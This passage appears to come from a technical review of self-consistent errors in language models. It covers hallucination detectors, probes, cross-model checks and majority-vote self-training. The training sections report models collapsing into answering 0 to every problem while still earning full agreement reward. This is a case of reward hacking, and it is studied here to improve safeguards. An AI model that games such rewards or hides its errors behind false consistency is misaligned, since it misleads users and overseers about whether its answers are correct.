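| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy did worse than guessing on self-consistent errors. These errors have almost no entropy by definition, while some correct answers vary between samples, so the errors look more reliable than the correct answers. The other detectors also got worse, which is more telling because the researchers did not use those detectors' signals to select the errors. Even the probes lost about a tenth of a point or more, which suggests that a self-consistent error resembles a correct answer inside the network as well as in the output.

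### Is agreement a good guide on average?

Agreement could still be a good guide overall if such errors were rare. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this in July 2026 on two sets of hard questions, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options) and AIME (a mathematics competition). For an assignment, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course sampled 50 answers per question from three sizes of GPT-4.1, for a total of 265,000 answers.

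Ding calculated the rank correlation between the share of samples that gave the most common answer and whether that answer was correct. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, where zero would mean that agreement did not help predict correctness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.74 in a small follow-up with ten samples for each of 48 questions, so the correlation can exceed 0.6. The tests required reasoning, and the correlation may differ for simple facts.

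GPT-4.1, the largest model, gave the most consistent answers but had the weakest correlations. On the same GPQA questions, its average agreement was 89%, compared with 82% for GPT-4.1 mini, but its most common answer was correct slightly less often (48% vs. 52%). Even when at least 80% of its samples agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. Prompting GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step before answering lowered the error rate among its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

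Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to examine why wrong samples agree. For each question, they estimated how often the model chose each wrong answer in other runs. They then simulated samples by drawing answers independently according to these frequencies. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in wrong runs on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. In a separate test on five open models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement.

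Wrong samples therefore agree mainly because the model has a stable preference for one wrong answer. Drawing more samples measures that preference more precisely but does not show that the answer is wrong.

More recent models also give consistent wrong answers when the prompt varies. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from four finance datasets. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing, translating or reordering the options, with three variants of each kind. About 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent, and of those, 77.7% were identical across all the variants.

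Consistency was still useful in this experiment. Keeping only highly consistent answers would cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. It would also discard about two correct answers for every wrong one, and most of the errors would remain.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations* (February 2026), Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi examined what hallucination detectors measure. They applied four simple detectors, including one adapted from SelfCheckGPT, to multiple-choice answers from 16 older models. For each detector and test set, they checked whether the average scores for right and wrong answers differed. They then compared, in the same way, questions whose answers stayed mostly the same when the prompt changed with questions whose answers varied.

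The detectors' scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 combinations, but between right and wrong answers in only six. This suggests that the detectors track consistency more reliably than correctness. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that they measure consistency and not correctness. That is too strong, because scores did differ between right and wrong answers in half of the combinations, and statistical significance does not show how large a difference is.

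The problem was clearest on TruthfulQA, where none of the four detectors significantly separated right answers from wrong ones. Most errors there persisted across prompts, as one would expect of widespread misconceptions. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, the answers changed much more often. Reordering the options left Llama-2-13B-Chat's accuracy close to 35% but changed its answer on about 60% of the questions.

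### What probes can catch

Probes can catch some confident errors of both kinds. When a model gets a question wrong that it can answer, its activations may still differ from those behind a correct answer, and the difference seems similar across prompts. In HACK, a probe trained on errors from one type of prompt detected errors from another type with accuracy usually within five percentage points of that of a probe trained on the second type.

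The AUROC figures for the two kinds of probe show that the choice of training questions matters more on self-consistent errors, where the model has probably never learned the answer.

### What a second model can catch

*Too Consistent to Detect* proposes adding a probe on a second model. This model reads the question and the first model's answer, and the probe reads the second model's activations. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the error scores from the two probes, the combined score is

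$$s = (1-\lambda)s_1 + \lambda s_2$$

where the researchers choose $\lambda$ on validation questions. The second model only has to read the text once, so the check is much cheaper than sampling ten more answers. Adding it raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 with probes trained on the same question set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 with probes trained on the other one.

Even a small second model helped detect Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879. The probe on the larger Llama scored 0.874 by itself, so Qwen's activations added little.

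The method works because models often make different mistakes. The 70-billion-parameter Llama consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. In HACK, the errors that two models made on questions both could answer overlapped by 9% to 16%. A second model should therefore catch many cases like the Arctic fox.

It is less likely to catch a misconception that both models learned. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and one of three Claude models both got a GPQA question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 50% to 71% of cases, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. These figures come from only 12 to 15 questions per pair, and a few of the official answers may be wrong. But they fit a larger study of more than 350 models, cited by Zhang, Tang and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer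 60% of the time. The 9.6% figure is consistent with these results because it also counts questions the larger Llama answered correctly.

The finance experiment supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 cases that both models answered, about 3.5 times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Some of this excess probably arises because certain questions are hard for every model, even if the models get them wrong for different reasons. Disagreement between two models is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence of truth than their separate confidence levels suggest.

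### What varied prompts can catch

Asking the question in several ways is best suited to errors on known facts. Every such error in HACK disappears under at least one other prompt, and each type of prompt still produced correct answers to at least 86% of the known questions. A vote across several wordings should therefore usually favour the correct answer, such as the polar bear over the Arctic fox. Simhi and colleagues did not test such a vote, and the overlap they found between prompts suggests it would fail on some questions.

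Varying the prompt can also reveal a model's bias toward a position in a list. Ding shuffled the options in 48 GPQA questions and drew another 50 answers for each order. The most common answer had the same content after shuffling in only 35% of cases for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Much of the agreement among answers in the original order therefore came from the position of the options.

A false answer that the model gives under every wording passes this check. In an example from Ganesh and colleagues, the model must choose a treatment for a pregnant woman who is tested for Lyme disease. Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version both answered wrongly at first. When the researchers shuffled the options, the base model changed its answer, but the instruction-tuned model kept choosing tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy. Shuffling would therefore expose the base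 model's error but make the instruction-tuned model's more dangerous error look reliable.

### What outside evidence can catch

Outside evidence is the only one of these remedies that can correct a falsehood shared by all the models involved. Ganesh and colleagues tested it by retrieving Wikipedia passages for question sets from FACTOR and from FEVER, a collection of factual claims to verify. More answers became consistently correct. The conditions were favourable because both question sets also come from Wikipedia. A search helps less when the source omits the fact or repeats the misconception.

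Retrieval also made some answers less stable. Many questions that the model had always answered incorrectly now got different answers depending on the wording, because different wordings retrieved different documents. The search method matched individual words, so one that matches meaning might be less sensitive to wording. Ganesh and colleagues treat this instability as a drawback, but errors that change with the wording are easier to detect than errors that stay the same.

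To save time, a system might search only when the model seems uncertain, but it would then miss the model's confident errors. Catching these errors requires checking claims regardless of the model's confidence. If checking every claim is impractical, it makes sense to start with those where a mistake would do the most harm, such as claims about which antibiotic to give a pregnant woman.

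## When agreement is the reward and the majority is wrong

Training can create confident errors as well as fail to remove them. A majority-vote reward favors answers that match the most common answer among the model's own samples. This requires no outside facts, but it reinforces a wrong answer whenever that answer is the most common. FactTune and ACPO compute their agreement scores once, before training starts. In online training, the majority answer is recomputed from the current model's samples at every step, so each update influences the rewards for the next.

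Researchers have studied this mostly on mathematics and science problems, whose short answers are easy to compare and check. Extending their results to factual recall, such as naming a person's birthplace, is an inference.

### How a small lead grows

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4. In a vote of three, the wrong answer wins if it appears two or three times:

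$$3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 + 0.6^3 = 0.432 + 0.216 = 0.648$$

In a vote of 15, the figure rises to 78.7%.

Common training algorithms compare each sample's reward with the average for the same question. When all three samples agree, none of them beats the average, so the question has no effect on the weights. The other 72% of votes split two to one, and the wrong answer has the majority in 60% of those. On average, training therefore makes the wrong answer more likely, which helps it win the next vote:

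| Probability of the wrong answer | Chance it wins a vote of three | Average reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 64.8% | 0.76 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 78.4% | 0.79 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 89.6% | 0.84 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 97.2% | 0.91 | 10% |

The average reward is the share of samples that match the majority, and it rises as accuracy falls.

Accuracy across many questions can still improve. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, it gives the right answer with probability 0.6. On the other 40, it gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right answer otherwise. A single sample is then right 52% of the time on average. If training makes the model always give the answer it initially favoured on each question, accuracy rises to 60%, but the model now gives the wrong answer to the other 40 questions every time.

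Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, state the general result as a proposition for a single question $x$. Let $y^*$ be the answer to which the model $\pi$ gives the highest probability. The model draws $n$ samples, and an answer earns 1 if it is the most frequent among them and 0 otherwise. Under gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the objective, $\pi(y^*|x)$ converges to 1, even if $y^*$ is false.

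The objective in the proposition penalises drifting from the starting model, and the probability reaches 1 only if this penalty is negligible. Under the formula for the optimal model given earlier, an answer that starts at 0.6 and always wins the vote ends at 0.80 when $\beta$ is 1, and above 0.9999 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The proposition also does not account for two effects that matter in practice, which are that luck in the early votes can let another answer overtake the favourite and that training on one question changes the answers to others.

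### From early gains to one answer for everything

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra mathematical pretraining. At each step, the model generated 32 answers to each of 16 problems and received a reward for every answer that matched the majority.

Accuracy on competition problems outside the training data rose early, roughly doubling at its peak with each of three training sets. With two of the sets, the peak matched the accuracy achieved by training on correct answers. With the third, a harder collection called DAPO, it reached about 75% of that level.

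On DAPO, accuracy fell sharply after about 400 to 600 steps, while training on correct answers kept improving the model. As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. By then the model was writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. A similar collapse occurred on the easier MATH problems after more than two passes through the data.

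This happened because the model learned to give every problem the same answer, the trivial solution that Pres and colleagues warn about. The proposition alone doesn't explain it, since accuracy would have levelled off if the model had only converged on its original most common answer to each problem.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, April 2026) gives an especially clear example. After 846 steps of training on science problems with majority-vote rewards, Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer to every problem. In one of the two responses the paper prints, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose must be dissolved in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, and then answered 0. In the other, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because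 all the samples agreed. The model could still solve these two problems, but training had taught it to answer 0 instead of giving its solutions.

Whether majority-vote rewards help depends on what the model already knows. In the main experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only models specialised in mathematics kept their gains. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on mathematics even as its reward rose. The researchers then continued pretraining the base version of this model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on worked-out reasoning. After that, majority-vote rewards improved it. If the same holds for facts, majority-vote training is riskiest on obscure subjects, where the model knows least.

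### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Short runs usually don't collapse, even though many of the votes are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (October 2026) offered an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step adds up the contributions of many questions, which all act on the same weights. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore does little damage by itself, but many wrong votes can do harm if they push the weights in the same direction.

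Let $R$ be the size of the misdirection caused by wrong votes, relative to the update that correct labels would produce. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ questions in a batch have a wrong majority, then

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

Here $s_e$ is the typical size of an error's contribution, and $s_g$ is the typical size of a correctly labelled question's contribution. The alignment $\rho_e$ measures how closely the contributions of two errors point in the same direction on average, and $\rho_g$ measures the same for two correctly labelled questions. An alignment of zero means that the contributions share no direction on average.

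Larger batches cancel unrelated errors but not shared ones. Suppose 40% of the votes are wrong, the contributions are equal in size, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02. If the errors share no direction, $R$ falls from 0.26 with 256 questions per batch to 0.04 with 10,000. If the errors are as aligned as the correct contributions, $R$ falls only from 0.45 to 0.40.

In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors were about as unaligned as random rewards would be. The first training batch contained 76 usable questions for which the majority answer was wrong. The researchers estimate that the combined update still raised the chance of a correct answer on 82% of them.

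Wilson and colleagues showed how much the pattern of errors matters by using deliberately wrong labels on a smaller model. They compared the direction of each update with that of the correct one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When they flipped about 20% of the labels at random, the estimate was 1.01, which is 1 within sampling error. When they flipped the same share by a rule based on response length, it fell to 0.29. With 31% flipped by that rule, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

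Training on some problems can correct wrong majority answers on others. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 hard test problems. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The proposition cannot explain this because it treats each question separately.

Training on correct labels still gave better results. On the 500 test problems, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from correct labels. But it raised the accuracy of a vote over 64 answers by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 for correct labels. The model mostly learned to give on its first attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting.

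These runs were also short, covering 5,120 questions (20 steps of 256), while the decline on DAPO began after at least 6,400. The small batches on DAPO may have contributed to the collapse too. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per batch, while in Qwen3-4B-Base the shared signal exceeded the noise only at roughly 37 to 50. They used a different model, so this is only a possible explanation.

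Factual questions may benefit less from this cancellation. Learning one painter's birthplace doesn't help a model with the next painter's in the way that algebra learned on one problem helps with another, so there is less of a shared signal to outweigh the errors. Some factual errors also follow a common rule. A model that tends to name a country's capital when it hasn't learned a person's birthplace will make the same mistake about many people, and majority votes would reinforce that tendency. Wilson and colleagues expect majority-vote rewards to fail on widely held misconceptions and when training repeats the same questions.

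### Which answer a question locks into

*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, November 2026) examines repeated training on the same questions. The researchers trained three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They counted a question as locked in when one option reached a probability of 95%. They continued training on some sets of questions for 300 steps, and no other option took over in any of the 1,792 questions that had locked in.

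Their method predicts which answer will win, before training starts. In the simplest case, each option has its own score and two options are well ahead of the rest. If $g$ is the gap between the logits of these two, the runner-up wins with probability

$$P = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\eta$ is the effective size of a training step, and $\sigma$ measures the luck of the early votes. If the gap is half of $\sigma\sqrt{\eta}$, the runner-up wins about 31% of the time. If it is twice that amount, the runner-up wins only 2% of the time. Early luck can therefore rescue a correct answer that starts slightly behind, or sink one that starts slightly ahead.

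This formula predicted poorly for real networks, where all the options share weights. Lowering the probability of a third option can pull down one of the two leaders more than the other. Hwang and colleagues therefore measured these interactions in the untrained network and simulated the votes. The simulation predicted the winners better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes, although its probabilities were not well calibrated. In sets of 64 questions trained together, the initial favourite won 68% of the time, close to the predicted 67%. Without shared weights, it would have won 83% of the time.

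A developer could use such predictions to find questions whose outcome is still open and use outside checks on those. For the smallest Qwen model, the top answer was wrong and the second-ranked answer was right on 113 of the 500 questions. The method would miss confident errors, though, because a question looks settled when a false answer starts far ahead. It also covers only single-letter answers. A question about a birthplace has far more possible answers, often several tokens long.

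### How training erases the warning signs

Lock-in removes the disagreement that SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy rely on. If a question has one wrong answer and one right one, the signals change as follows:

| Probability of the wrong answer | Semantic entropy | Chance that ten samples all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 90% |

A right answer that becomes equally certain gives the same values.

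Disagreement among samples can vanish without any loss of accuracy. Shafayat and colleagues also trained their model on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, without using the correct answers. The model's samples came to agree on a single answer to nearly every problem, but accuracy stayed high. They suggest that with so few problems, the samples soon agreed on each one and training had nothing left to reinforce. Any problem the model still got wrong would then show as much agreement as the ones it got right.

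Training can also increase agreement without majority-vote rewards. When Wilson and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the average share of samples that gave the most common answer rose from 38% to 55% over 26 steps. That answer was correct on 34% of the questions in the first step and 37% in the last. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model look more certain than its accuracy justifies, even when every reward is accurate.

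Diversity-oriented fine-tuning, from July 2026, is meant to restore the lost spread by training for varied answers. This helps a detector only if it spreads out wrong answers more than right ones. In an invented example, a model gives a false answer with probability 0.98 and a well-known fact with probability 0.9999. Ten samples all agree on the false answer 82% of the time and on the fact 99.9% of the time. Halving the gap between the logits, as sampling at temperature 2 does, lowers these figures to 26% and 91%, so disagreement becomes common for the false answer but stays rare for the fact.

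The approach works only if the earlier training leaves some difference in certainty between the true and false answers. If the false answer had also reached 0.9999, flattening the probabilities would affect both answers equally. A simpler option, which would need testing, is to keep a copy of the starting model and measure agreement among its answers, since later training cannot make them less varied.

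### Comparing the safeguards

If the labels are fixed before training, the model can't change them by changing its answers. Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model vote on every problem, stored the majority answers, and trained the model to match them. A model that answers 0 to everything then earns a reward only where the stored answer is 0. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as online voting.

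Wilson and colleagues found that labels stored from the starting model gave weaker updates than the current model's labels. At step 20, the stored labels delivered only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for current labels, even though they were almost as accurate (33% of majorities were correct, compared with 35%). This is consistent with the stable run, because weaker updates may only slow training down. Training on stored labels also still rewards every mistake in them.

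A single round of offline training, as in FactTune and ACPO, has much the same advantages and limits. One round may be enough, since in ACPO's second round agreement rose while factual precision fell. This result is the closest evidence from factual writing that repeated training on agreement can go wrong.

Early stopping keeps the gains from online voting and avoids the later collapse. Setting aside 1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems with known answers, was enough to find a stopping point close to the best one on other tests too. A similar check for biographies would need a small set of fact-checked questions. But average accuracy can rise while wrong answers lock in. In the example with 100 questions, it rose from 52% to 60% while 40 wrong answers became certain, so early stopping would not have ended that training.

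Choosing easier questions also delays collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the one-third of DAPO questions for which the starting model's sampled answers agreed most. Three passes through this subset produced no collapse, and accuracy was comparable to training on all of DAPO with correct answers. For factual questions, however, this selection would also keep those on which the model repeats the same misconception in every sample.

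Another option is to reward more than the final answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* proposes CoVo, which checks how early and how steadily the reasoning steps point to the final answer. On MMLU, an average of 82% of the steps behind correct answers already favoured the final answer, compared with 24% for wrong ones. CoVo's reward stayed accurate for longer than a majority vote's, but the models trained with it were at most 0.4 points more accurate on the 500 MATH test problems. If a misconception leads the model to favour a wrong answer from the first step, that answer would still earn a high reward.

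Only outside checks can reliably reverse a majority that is wrong from the start, but they need not cover every question. Wilson and colleagues expect correct labels to help most with errors that recur across many questions, so checking a few examples of a common misconception could be especially valuable. Questions where the top two answers are nearly tied are also worth checking, because a label can still decide the outcome. A developer should also check a random sample of unanimous answers.
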